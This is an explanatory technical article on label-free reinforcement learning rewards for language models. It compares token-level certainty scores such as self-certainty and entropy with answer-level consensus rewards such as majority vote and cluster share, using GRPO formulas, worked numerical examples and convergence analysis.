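# Token-level certainty and answer-level consensus as label-free rewards for language models

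## Training a language model without an answer key

A label-free reward is a score for training a language model that needs no reference answer, human rating or outside checker. Developers usually teach a model to reason by reinforcement learning. For example, the model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and training makes successful responses more probable. Label-free methods instead derive the score from the model itself. Token-level certainty measures how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on a few options as it writes. Answer-level consensus measures how much the final answers agree across several responses to the same question. Nearly all the experiments that compare the two use models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and many of those models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

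### Probabilities over the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability given the prompt and the text so far. The model first learns these probabilities in pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining as raising the average log-probability of the actual next token across trillions of tokens of text. Every token counts equally, whatever the quality of the text, so after pretraining alone a high probability means only that text of this kind tends to continue this way.

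To produce a response, a program draws a token from the distribution, appends it and repeats. A setting named temperature, $T$, reshapes the distribution before the draw:

$$p_T(v) \propto p(v)^{1/T}$$

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A temperature of $T=1$ leaves these probabilities unchanged. At $T=0.5$ the top token's probability rises to 0.94, and at $T=2$ it falls to 0.47. As $T$ approaches zero, the program always picks the top token, which is called greedy decoding. At ordinary temperatures, two runs on the same question can sample different tokens and reach different answers.

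Shannon entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

With natural logarithms, the toy distribution has an entropy of 0.94. Four equally likely tokens would give 1.39, the maximum, and a distribution with everything on one token gives 0. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

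KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on their order. It is 0.43 from the uniform distribution to the toy one and 0.45 in the other direction. Work on label-free rewards uses KL divergence to measure how peaked a distribution is, and as a penalty that keeps a model near its starting point during training.

Entropy describes the whole distribution over next tokens, whereas surprisal, $-\log p(v)$, describes only the token drawn. If the sampler draws a token with probability 0.1, the surprisal is 2.30, although the entropy of the step is still 0.94. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) define both in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* and warn that neither is a probability of being correct unless it has been calibrated against outcomes.

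### Learning from a group of responses

A ground-truth reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses 1 and −1 instead, to the same effect. The usual method for turning these rewards into changes in the model's weights is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, about the same size as the model, to predict the reward a response will get, and compares the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

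For each question the current model writes a group of $G$ complete responses, or rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question and *DAPO* 16. A reward function scores each rollout, and GRPO converts the scores into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If seven of the eight are correct, the wrong one gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, including the mistakes in a correct solution. GRPO runs often sample far more responses per prompt than older methods do, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes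 to each advantage depending on the other rollouts.

The normalisation also removes the scale of the reward, so rewards of 1 and −1 work as well as 1 and 0. For the same reason, a group whose rewards differ only in the third decimal place produces advantages as large as a group whose rewards differ widely. This matters little for right-or-wrong scores but a good deal for a continuous quantity such as certainty.

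The update then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage $A$ and lowers the rest, within limits. If $\rho$ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, GRPO maximises the smaller of $\rho A$ and $\mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A$. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token with positive advantage by more than 20% does not improve the objective further. *DAPO* shows that this restricts rare tokens more than common ones. A token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability. In the *DAPO* team's first runs, entropy fell quickly until the responses in some groups were nearly identical, and the team raised $\varepsilon$ for the upper limit to 0.28 to counter this. Those runs had a full answer key, so a model can grow more certain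 in training even when certainty is not rewarded.

Many versions add a KL penalty, which subtracts $\beta$ times an estimate of the divergence between the current model and a frozen reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. *DAPO* omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point.

When every rollout for a question gets the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes no gradient apart from any KL penalty. *DAPO* found that the share of questions with all rollouts correct kept growing during training, so its system samples extra questions and discards those with all rollouts correct or all wrong. With label-free rewards, the effect depends on the method. If all sixteen rollouts end in the same answer, a majority vote rewards them equally, so the reward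 produces no gradient, whether the answer is right or wrong. Certainty scores almost never tie exactly, so the same sixteen rollouts would still update the model.

### Four ways to count a correct answer

Evaluation still needs an answer key even when training doesn't. Papers in this area report four numbers that are easy to confuse.

Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled response is correct. Avg@k estimates it by averaging the accuracy of $k$ samples per question. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular test, has only thirty questions a year, so a single run gives a noisy estimate. *DAPO* therefore repeats the test 32 times and reports avg@32.

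Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. With $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct, the standard estimator, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For three correct samples out of ten, pass@2 is 0.53. The shortcut $1-(1-0.3)^2$ gives 0.51, and that paper shows that it consistently underestimates pass@2.

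Maj@k is the accuracy of the most frequent answer among $k$ samples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports this metric for 64 samples as cons@64. The most frequent answer needs only a plurality of the samples, not a majority. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) states this rule explicitly, with ties broken at random, and notes that maj@k and pass@k are equal at $k=1$.

Pass@k and maj@k can give opposite results on the same samples. Suppose three of ten samples give the right answer, 12, while four give 15 and three give assorted other numbers. Pass@10 is then 1 and maj@10 is 0. If the seven wrong answers had all been different, maj@10 would also be 1. A vote depends on how the errors are distributed, and more samples do not help when a wrong answer is more probable than the right one. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) found that majority voting levels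 off quickly while pass@k keeps rising. It estimates that telling the top answer from the runner-up with 95 percent confidence can take up to about $4/(p_1-p_2)^2$ samples, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their probabilities. A gap of ten percentage points can therefore require about 400 samples, far more than the 16 or 64 in a training group, so chance partly decides the vote on close questions.

Comparing the two metrics also helps show what training has changed. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised maj@k but not pass@k, and the paper tentatively suggests that training had raised the probability of correct answers the model could already produce. Later work uses the term "sharpening" for this shift of probability toward outputs that were already likely.

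### Why do without labels

The most obvious reason to train without an answer key is that answer keys are expensive to make. To get 17,000 mathematics questions with answers that a program could check reliably, the *DAPO* team scraped the web and competition sites, annotated by hand, and had a language model rewrite questions so that each answer became an integer. For example, the model changed a question whose answer was $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$ to ask for $a+b+c$. Labels are harder to get outside mathematics. Yang and colleagues point out that every new task needs its own answer or test, that experts are expensive, and that open-ended questions may have several good answers. Paid labels can also be wrong. *DeepSeekMath* puts the error rate at about 20 percent in PRM800K, a set of step-by-step judgements by trained annotators.

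The second, more ambitious motive is to train models on questions whose answers people cannot check. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue that reliable labels become harder to obtain as models match or pass human experts in specialised fields. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The evidence bears on this motive only indirectly, because researchers need to know the right answers to tell whether a label-free reward works. They therefore mostly use questions with known answers and hide those answers during training. Success in these experiments shows that label-free rewards can save on labels, but it does not establish that they work on questions people cannot check.

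### Two older ideas

Rewarding certainty goes back to work on classifiers that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, trained a classifier to fit the labelled examples and to make low-entropy predictions on the rest, with a weight $\lambda$ on the entropy term. The method assumes that the classes are well separated, so a boundary that runs through a dense group of data points is probably in the wrong place. On artificial two-class problems, averaged over 75 set-ups, the unlabelled data modestly reduced the error rate of the same kind of classifier, from 14.9 to 14.1 percent, compared with 10.4 percent when every label was known. When they drew data that broke the assumption, with the true boundary cutting through the middle of each cluster, cross-validation set $\lambda$ close to zero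 and the unlabelled data did no harm. He et al. trace present-day certainty rewards back to this work through pseudo-labelling, which treats a classifier's confident guesses as labels. Intuitor, the method of *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), makes the model's self-certainty the only reward, so it has no labels to anchor the fit or to show when $\lambda$ should be lowered.

Consensus was first used to choose a model's answers, not to train it. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 worked solutions per question and took the most common final answer. They reasoned that correct solutions, however varied, agree more often than faulty ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 56.5 percent under greedy decoding to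 74.4 percent. Weighting each vote by the solution's length-normalised probability gave 74.1 percent. Choosing the answer with the highest average probability, however few solutions reached it, gave 22.1 percent. That last rule is a harsh test of certainty, since a single odd solution can win. The weighted vote is stronger evidence against certainty, because the model gave right and wrong solutions such similar probabilities that the weights hardly mattered. Voting only works when there is a fixed set of possible answers to count.

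*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) sampled 32 solutions per question from PaLM, kept those that ended in the most common answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. GSM8K accuracy, measured by majority vote before and after, rose from 74.4 to 82.1 percent, although no reference answers were used in training. The paper notes that the most common answer is "not necessarily a correct answer". The method relied on the fact that, in the paper's data, answers reached by a larger share of solutions were more often right, so wrong answers tended to contribute fewer training examples. The model was fine-tuned in a single round on a fixed set of solutions, whereas Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL) later used the vote as a reward and recomputed it as the model changed.

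One of Huang and colleagues' examples shows how consensus and certainty rewards can differ. A family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees and tips 20 percent. Two sampled solutions give the correct total of $108, and a third leaves out the appetizer and gives $96. A consensus reward depends only on the final answers, so it favours the first two. A certainty reward depends on the probabilities of the tokens in each solution, so it could favour the $96 solution if its wording was familiar to the model. If two solutions had left out the appetizer, consensus would have favoured $96, and only a signal from within the responses could have favoured the correct one.

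## How the two kinds of reward are computed

Both kinds of label-free reward give GRPO one number per rollout, but there is more than one formula for each.

### Scores from the next-token probabilities

Let $L$ be the number of tokens in a response, $V$ the vocabulary size, $p_t$ the next-token distribution at step $t$, and $y_t$ the token sampled from it.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, introduced self-certainty as a way to pick the best of many finished responses. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* then made it a training reward. Self-certainty is the average KL divergence from the uniform distribution $U$ to the model's distribution:

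$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t) = -\log V - \frac{1}{LV}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{v}\log p_t(v)$$

A flat distribution scores 0, and the score grows without bound as any token's probability approaches zero. The expanded formula in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has its signs reversed, which would give a flat distribution the highest score. Kang and colleagues note that leaving out the constant $\log V$ gives an equivalent measure. GRPO would compute the same advantages from it, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes any constant.

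The token entropy reward is minus the average Shannon entropy of the same distributions. Unlike self-certainty, it has an upper limit, which is 0. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used negative entropy as the only reward in a method called EM-RL. According to *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, EM-RL sums the entropies over the response. Later comparisons, including those by Jin and colleagues and by He and colleagues, average them instead.

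Other rewards use only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. One such reward, the length-normalised log-probability, is the average of $\log p_t(y_t)$ over the response, which is the negative of the average surprisal. Several papers call it "trajectory-level entropy", although it is based on surprisal, not entropy. The original EM-RL version did not divide by length, and *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added that step.

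Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, drop both the logarithm and the averaging and use the probability of the whole response, $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$. This probability is tiny for responses of realistic length, about $4\times10^{-44}$ for 1,000 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.1 per token. A 900-token response with the same average is 22,000 times as probable, so under GRPO a single rollout would often receive almost all of the group's reward. Instead of using GRPO, Li and colleagues train on each sampled response with a weight equal to its probability. They got better results by adding a constant such as 0.1 to the weight. For a long response, that constant makes up almost all of the weight, so those results are weak evidence about raw probability as a reward.

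The last of these scores is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) average this gap over only the tokens of the final answer in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*. To find the answer, they append "So the answer is" to the response, let the model continue, and search the response for text that matches the continuation. They use the average gap to rank ten candidate solutions per question, and use the rankings to train a separate reward model or to fine-tune the language model directly. Jin and colleagues average the gap over the whole response and use that average directly as a reward.

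| Reward | Formula | Depends on the token drawn at step $t$ | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\Vert\,p_t)$ | No | Yes |
| Token entropy | $-\frac{1}{L}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | No | Yes, but not in the original EM-RL |
| Log-probability | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | Yes | Yes |
| Raw sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | Yes | No |
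| Top-two gap | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_t \left(p_t^{(1)}-p_t^{(2)}\right)$ | No | Yes, over the response or the answer |

The rewards marked "No" in the table's third column still depend indirectly on the sampled tokens, because each token becomes part of the context for every later step. If responses were one token long, all rollouts for a question would share one distribution and so one self-certainty score, and GRPO would have no differences in reward to learn from. The log-probability reward would still favour the more likely tokens. In longer responses, self-certainty favours early choices that lead to peaked distributions later, whether or not those choices were likely.

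### When self-certainty and entropy disagree

He and colleagues describe raising self-certainty and lowering entropy as functionally similar, and both do favour peaked distributions. However, they can rank the same two distributions in opposite orders. For a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Measure | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (lower is more certain) | 0.17 | 0.71 |
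| Top-two gap (higher is more certain) | 0.96 | 0.002 |
| Self-certainty (higher is more certain) | 2.08 | 2.42 |

The 0.97 distribution is far more certain by both entropy and the top-two gap. Self-certainty is higher for the other distribution, even though sampling from it would choose between two tokens with nearly equal probability.

The difference comes from the weights. Self-certainty averages $-\log p(v)$ over the vocabulary with equal weight $1/V$, so a token that will almost never be sampled counts as much as the most likely one. Lowering one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 adds $\log(10)/4 = 0.58$ to the score in this example. Entropy weights each token by its own probability, so the two unlikely tokens in the 0.5 distribution contribute only 0.014 of its 0.71 nats. Self-certainty therefore mostly measures how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens, and it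 can be high even when the model is split between two good ones.

The order of the arguments in the KL divergence causes this. Reversing it gives $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,U) = \log V - H(p)$, which always ranks distributions as entropy does.

Averaging over only the most likely tokens also changes the ranking. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) defines token confidence as the average of $-\log p$ over the top $k$ tokens. With $k=2$, the 0.97 distribution scores 2.32 and the 0.5 distribution scores 0.70, which matches the ranking by entropy. With $k=4$, which covers the whole vocabulary here, they score 3.46 and 3.80, so the 0.5 distribution ranks higher, as it does under self-certainty.

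The tail is much larger in a real model. Jin and colleagues report an average self-certainty of about 24 early in training for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-based model. Its vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, so $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,U)$ cannot exceed $\log V$, which is about 11.9. A self-certainty of 24 means the geometric mean of the token probabilities is about $3\times10^{-16}$. Self-certainty rose to between 31 and 36 after 100 steps under four different certainty rewards. A rise of 10 corresponds to dividing that geometric mean by about 22,000, which could happen in the tail without noticeably changing what the model writes.

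In these runs, though, the average surprisal of the drawn tokens also fell, from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21, so the model's output became more predictable. The four-token example shows that the two measures can diverge, but they may still move together over a whole training run.

### Scores from the final answers

For a majority vote, a program extracts the final answers $a_1,\dots,a_G$ from a group of rollouts, finds the most frequent one, $a^*$, and assigns

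$$r_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, reward responses that match the majority answer. For each question they sample 64 responses, use all of them to choose the majority answer, and train on only 32. Using more responses for the vote makes it more stable, and training on fewer saves computation. They sample at a temperature of 0.6 for most models, so the vote shares reflect a somewhat sharper distribution than the model's own. Their published pseudo-code has no special rule for ties. It takes the top entry of a Python counter, which in a tie is the answer that appeared first.

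*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a majority vote reduces the distribution of answers to a yes-or-no label. An answer that loses the vote by 31 to 33 gets the same reward as one that appears once. The paper supports this objection with a theorem that the vote cannot carry more information about correctness than the rollouts do. The theorem is true, but the same limit applies to any score computed from the rollouts alone.

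The cluster-share reward keeps more of the distribution. It comes from Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), the method of Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*. EMPO sorts the rollouts into clusters whose answers mean the same thing, using pattern-matching rules for mathematics and a small language model for free text. Each rollout's reward is its cluster's share of the group:

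$$r_i = \frac{|c(i)|}{G}$$

Here $|c(i)|$ is the number of rollouts in the same cluster as rollout $i$. This count includes rollout $i$ itself, so even a unique answer gets a reward of $1/G$. Excluding rollout $i$ and dividing by $G-1$ would give the same advantages, because it shifts and rescales every reward in the group by the same amounts.

Some rollouts have no readable answer. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) gives such a rollout zero reward and excludes it from the total used to compute the other shares. Without such a rule, a program that treated "no answer" as an answer could reward a group of rollouts for failing in the same way. The paper also adds a small reward for putting the answer in the expected format.

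Semantic entropy measures disagreement across the whole group. If the clusters have shares $s_1, s_2, \dots$, it is

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c s_c\log s_c$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when all the answers agree and $\log G$ when they all differ. It has one value for the whole group, so using it directly as the reward in GRPO would not distinguish one rollout from another. EMPO's stated aim is to lower semantic entropy, which it does approximately by rewarding cluster share. It also uses semantic entropy to filter the training questions, dropping those above an upper threshold, where the answers are too scattered to trust, and those below a lower one, where the answers are already nearly unanimous and more training could make the model overconfident.

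### One group of rollouts under three rewards

In this example with invented numbers, a model writes eight rollouts for one question. Four give the answer 12, three give 15 and one gives 9. The table shows each rollout's self-certainty and the advantage that GRPO would compute from each reward.

| Answer | Self-certainty | Advantage: majority vote | Advantage: cluster share | Advantage: self-certainty |
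|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | +1.00 | +0.77 | +0.61 |
| 12 | 22 | +1.00 | +0.77 | −0.04 |
| 12 | 21 | +1.00 | +0.77 | −0.37 |
| 12 | 20 | +1.00 | +0.77 | −0.69 |
| 15 | 27 | −1.00 | −0.26 | +1.59 |
| 15 | 26 | −1.00 | −0.26 | +1.27 |
| 15 | 19 | −1.00 | −0.26 | −1.02 |
| 9 | 18 | −1.00 | −2.32 | −1.35 |

For the majority vote, half the rewards are 1 and half are 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The cluster shares are 0.5 for the 12s, 0.375 for the 15s and 0.125 for the single 9. Across the rollouts, they have a mean of 0.406 and a standard deviation of 0.121, so the 15s fall only slightly below average while the 9 falls far below. Self-certainty has a mean of 22.1 and a standard deviation of 3.06. Its two largest advantages go to rollouts that answer 15, and three of the four 12s get negative advantages.

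If 12 is correct, the majority vote gives exactly the same advantages as a ground-truth reward. Cluster share gives every rollout an advantage with the right sign, but the sizes differ from those under a ground-truth reward. It penalises the rollout that answered 9 about nine times as heavily as each one that answered 15, although both answers are equally wrong. Self-certainty gives the right sign for only three of the eight rollouts, and its strongest effect would be to make two wrong solutions more probable.

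If 15 is correct, a ground-truth reward would give each rollout that answered 15 an advantage of +1.29 and every other rollout −0.77. Majority vote then gives the wrong sign to seven rollouts, all but the one that answered 9. Cluster share gets the same seven signs wrong but penalises the correct answers much less, at −0.26 instead of −1. Self-certainty gets six signs right. It mainly reinforces two of the correct rollouts, but it penalises the third and rewards one that answered 12. If 9 were correct, all three rewards would penalise the only correct rollout, cluster share most severely.

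When the vote picks a wrong answer, fewer rewards are wrong if the errors are scattered. Suppose only one of the eight rollouts had given the correct 15, two had given 12 and the other five had each given a different wrong answer. The vote would choose 12, but the five scattered errors would still get the correct reward of 0, so only three of the eight rewards would be wrong. He et al. measure the correctness of the rewards separately, as reward accuracy, and call rewards that are correct despite a wrong vote "lucky hits".

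The example also shows why adding the raw scores is a poor way to combine the two families. The standard deviation of self-certainty is about 25 times that of cluster share, so self-certainty would largely determine the sum. When Joarder and colleagues added the rewards before normalising them in a diagnostic run, self-certainty dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten. They therefore normalise each reward within the group before combining them.

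### How consensus and certainty are related

Both families reduce randomness in what the model writes, but in different parts of it. Let $Y$ be a complete response to a fixed question and $A$ its final answer. A program extracts $A$ from the text of $Y$, so anyone who knows the response also knows the answer, and $H(Y,A)=H(Y)$. The chain rule for entropy then gives

$$H(Y) = H(A) + H(Y \mid A)$$

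$H(A)$ is the uncertainty about which answer the model will reach. $H(Y\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the answer is known, including its method, the order of its steps and its wording. Semantic entropy estimates $H(A)$ from a sample of responses.

Suppose a model can write only four responses to a question, each with a probability of 0.25. Two are different solutions ending in 12, and two are different solutions ending in 15. The total entropy is 1.39 nats, with 0.69 from the answer, $H(A)$, and 0.69 from the choice of solution given the answer, $H(Y\mid A)$. Training could halve the total in two ways. If the model always answers 12 but still uses both solutions equally often, $H(A)$ falls to 0 and $H(Y\mid A)$ stays at 0.69. If it keeps one solution for each answer, $H(Y\mid A)$ falls to 0 but $H(A)$ stays at 0.69, because its answers are still split evenly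 between 12 and 15.

Consensus rewards act directly only on $H(A)$, because two responses with the same answer always get the same reward. He et al. show that one ideal update with cluster share multiplies the probability of every response that reaches a given answer by the same factor, so the relative probabilities of those responses don't change. Actual training can still reduce the variety of solutions as a side effect, because GRPO reinforces the particular solutions it sampled and all responses depend on the same weights.

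Certainty rewards act on both terms, and in long responses most of the entropy is in $H(Y\mid A)$. At an average of 0.3 nats per token, a 500-token response has about 150 nats of entropy. A hundred equally likely answers would account for only 4.6 nats. A certainty reward can therefore rise substantially as the wording becomes more uniform, even if the model remains just as divided about the answer. At the extreme, a model that always writes the same response also always gives the same answer, but the converse does not hold.

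Li and colleagues arrive at their raw-probability reward by way of majority voting, and their derivation makes the connection exact. If a response's reward is its own probability, the expected reward is

$$\sum_y P(Y=y)^2$$

The expected value of Li and colleagues' reward is the chance that two independently sampled responses are identical, word for word. With cluster share, the expected reward for a large group is $\sum_a P(A=a)^2$, the chance that two responses reach the same answer. Both are sums of squared probabilities, the first over whole responses and the second over answers. In the invented group of eight, the average cluster share is 0.41, while the chance that two long responses match exactly is practically zero. Li and colleagues argue that their reward keeps the benefits of voting without extracting answers. That would follow if each answer had only one possible solution text.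 Otherwise, the reward also favours answers that the model always writes up the same way over answers that it reaches by many routes.

None of these entropies depends on which answer is correct. If a model gives 12 half the time and 15 half the time, $H(A)$ falls by the same amount whether training moves the probability to 12 or to 15. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) makes the same point about the entropy of whole responses, which does not depend on whether the reasoning is valid.

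### What averaging over tokens changes

The identity for $H(Y)$ concerns whole responses, whereas the token entropy reward comes from individual steps. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, prove the connection between them for any model that writes one token at a time:

$$H(Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L} H(p_t)\right]$$

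For responses sampled from the model's own distribution, the expected sum of token entropies equals the entropy of the whole response, provided that entropy is finite. The negative log-probability of a sampled response, $-\log P(Y)$, has the same expected value. The two quantities can differ for an individual response because $-\log P(Y)$ uses the probability of the token sampled at each step, while token entropy averages over all possible next tokens.

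Summed token entropy and log-probability also behave differently as rewards. A change in the model's weights can lower $H(Y)$ by making low-entropy responses more likely, or by making the distributions within each response more peaked. GRPO treats the reward as a fixed number for each finished response, so with summed token entropy as the reward, its update accounts only for the first effect. Huang, Yu and colleagues show that the full gradient needs an additional term that lowers the entropy at each step directly. With log-probability as the reward, the corresponding term averages to zero, so the reward alone gives the full gradient. *No Free Lunch* states that training on the token entropy reward is equivalent to minimising entropy, but a standard policy-gradient update with that reward follows only part of the entropy gradient.

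Dividing by the length $L$ further weakens the link between the reward and the entropy of the whole response. The sum of the token entropies equals that entropy on average, but this no longer holds after dividing by $L$, because $L$ varies between responses. Suppose one response takes 100 tokens with 0.2 nats each, 20 in total, and another takes 400 tokens with 0.1 nats each, 40 in total. The summed reward is higher for the shorter response, and the averaged reward is higher for the longer one. If training moves probability from the short response to the long one, the averaged reward improves although the entropy of the whole response has risen. Adding predictable text can therefore raise the averaged reward, while the summed reward favours short responses.

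Self-certainty fits the identity less closely still, even when it is not divided by length. The chain rule holds for entropy, but $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t)$ is not a function of entropy, as the four-token example showed. Summing it over a response therefore does not give $H(Y)$ or any fixed function of $H(Y)$, and a rise in self-certainty does not by itself show that $H(A)$ or $H(Y\mid A)$ has fallen.

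## What the mathematics predicts for each reward

He et al. argue that every reward computed from a model's own outputs sharpens the distribution the model started with. They prove this for the majority vote under two assumptions, sketch a proof for several other rewards, and leave self-certainty for a separate analysis. Their theorem treats each question in isolation. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) also accounts for the parameters that questions share, and predicts a kind of collapse that sharpening alone cannot produce.

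### One question under a majority vote

The analysis starts from a standard objective, the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

If the reward $r$ stays fixed, the best policy has a closed form, in which $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

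A majority vote gives rewards of 1 and 0. Every response that reaches the winning answer therefore gains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ before normalisation, and the rest gain nothing. If $p$ is the total probability of the winning answer, one ideal update multiplies its odds by the same factor:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and a starting share of 0.40, the first update raises the odds from 0.67 to 1.81 and the share to 0.64. Two more updates raise the share to 0.83 and then 0.93. The calculation is the same whether or not the answer is correct.

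The repeated gains depend on a moving reference, because He and colleagues measure the penalty from the current model at each update. If the reference were frozen at the starting model, the share would stop at 0.64. Even so, a penalty with a frozen reference can be very weak. With $\beta = 0.04$, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the odds are multiplied by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. He and colleagues use no penalty in their default runs, so $\beta$ in the theorem describes an idealised step rather than a setting of those runs.

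The theorem states that repeated updates drive $p$ to 1 at a geometric rate, given two assumptions:

- The winning answer stays the same throughout training.
- Every update raises its probability.

The second assumption, as stated, is too weak for the proof. For example, a share that goes from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.55 and then 0.575 could keep rising forever without passing 0.60. The appendix therefore assumes that each real update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal one.

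The theorem's rate applies only to ideal updates, each of which multiplies the probability left on other answers by $e^{-1/\beta}$. If each update covers only a fraction $\eta$ of the distance to the ideal one, the factor near convergence is $1-\eta(1-e^{-1/\beta})$. For $\beta=1$, the factor is 0.37 with ideal updates and 0.94 with $\eta=0.1$. Cutting the remaining probability tenfold therefore takes about 35 updates with $\eta=0.1$, compared with two or three ideal updates.

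Plain gradient steps may not satisfy even the weaker condition. As the rollouts come to agree, the gradient shrinks, so each update covers a smaller fraction of the remaining probability. Under Ding's formula for three rollouts, the remaining probability eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of updates, so the share still tends to 1, but more slowly than geometrically.

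He and colleagues tested the theorem by training on four single questions from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The winning answers started with shares of 7 to 15 percent and reached 98.5 to 99.8 percent by step 50, and no winner changed. Between steps 20 and 50, the remaining probability fell by an average of 8 to 12 percent per step, which is closer to a geometric decline than to $1/t$. An optimiser such as Adam, which enlarges steps when gradients are small, could explain the difference.

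With 1,024 rollouts, the vote has little noise. With eight, the default in the longer runs, the first assumption is less safe. If a model answers 12 with probability 0.6 and 15 with probability 0.4, the vote picks 15 about 29 percent of the time, with ties broken at random. One ideal update at $\beta=1$ would then raise the probability of 15 to 0.64, making it the favourite. Real updates are much smaller, so this would take a run of such votes.

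In *PowerFlow*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) average the reward over every possible vote, so they do not need to assume a stable winner. If a less probable answer gets more votes than the most probable one (the favourite), swapping their counts gives a more probable outcome in which the favourite wins. The favourite therefore has the higher expected reward, and its probability tends to 1. The theorem covers only this average update, so a single run with few rollouts could still settle on the runner-up. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains an earlier version of the result, in which the initial favourite also wins whether it is right or wrong.

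The theorem also implies that final accuracy on the training questions equals the share whose most probable answer was correct at the start. Suppose 30 percent of a model's samples are correct, but its most probable answer is correct on 45 percent of the questions. Sharpening raises pass@1 from 30 to 45 percent, where it stays, because accuracy goes to 100 percent on the questions whose most probable answer was correct and to zero on the rest. He and colleagues attribute collapse to confidence that does not match correctness, but this mechanism alone cannot push accuracy on the training questions below that of the model's initial most probable answers.

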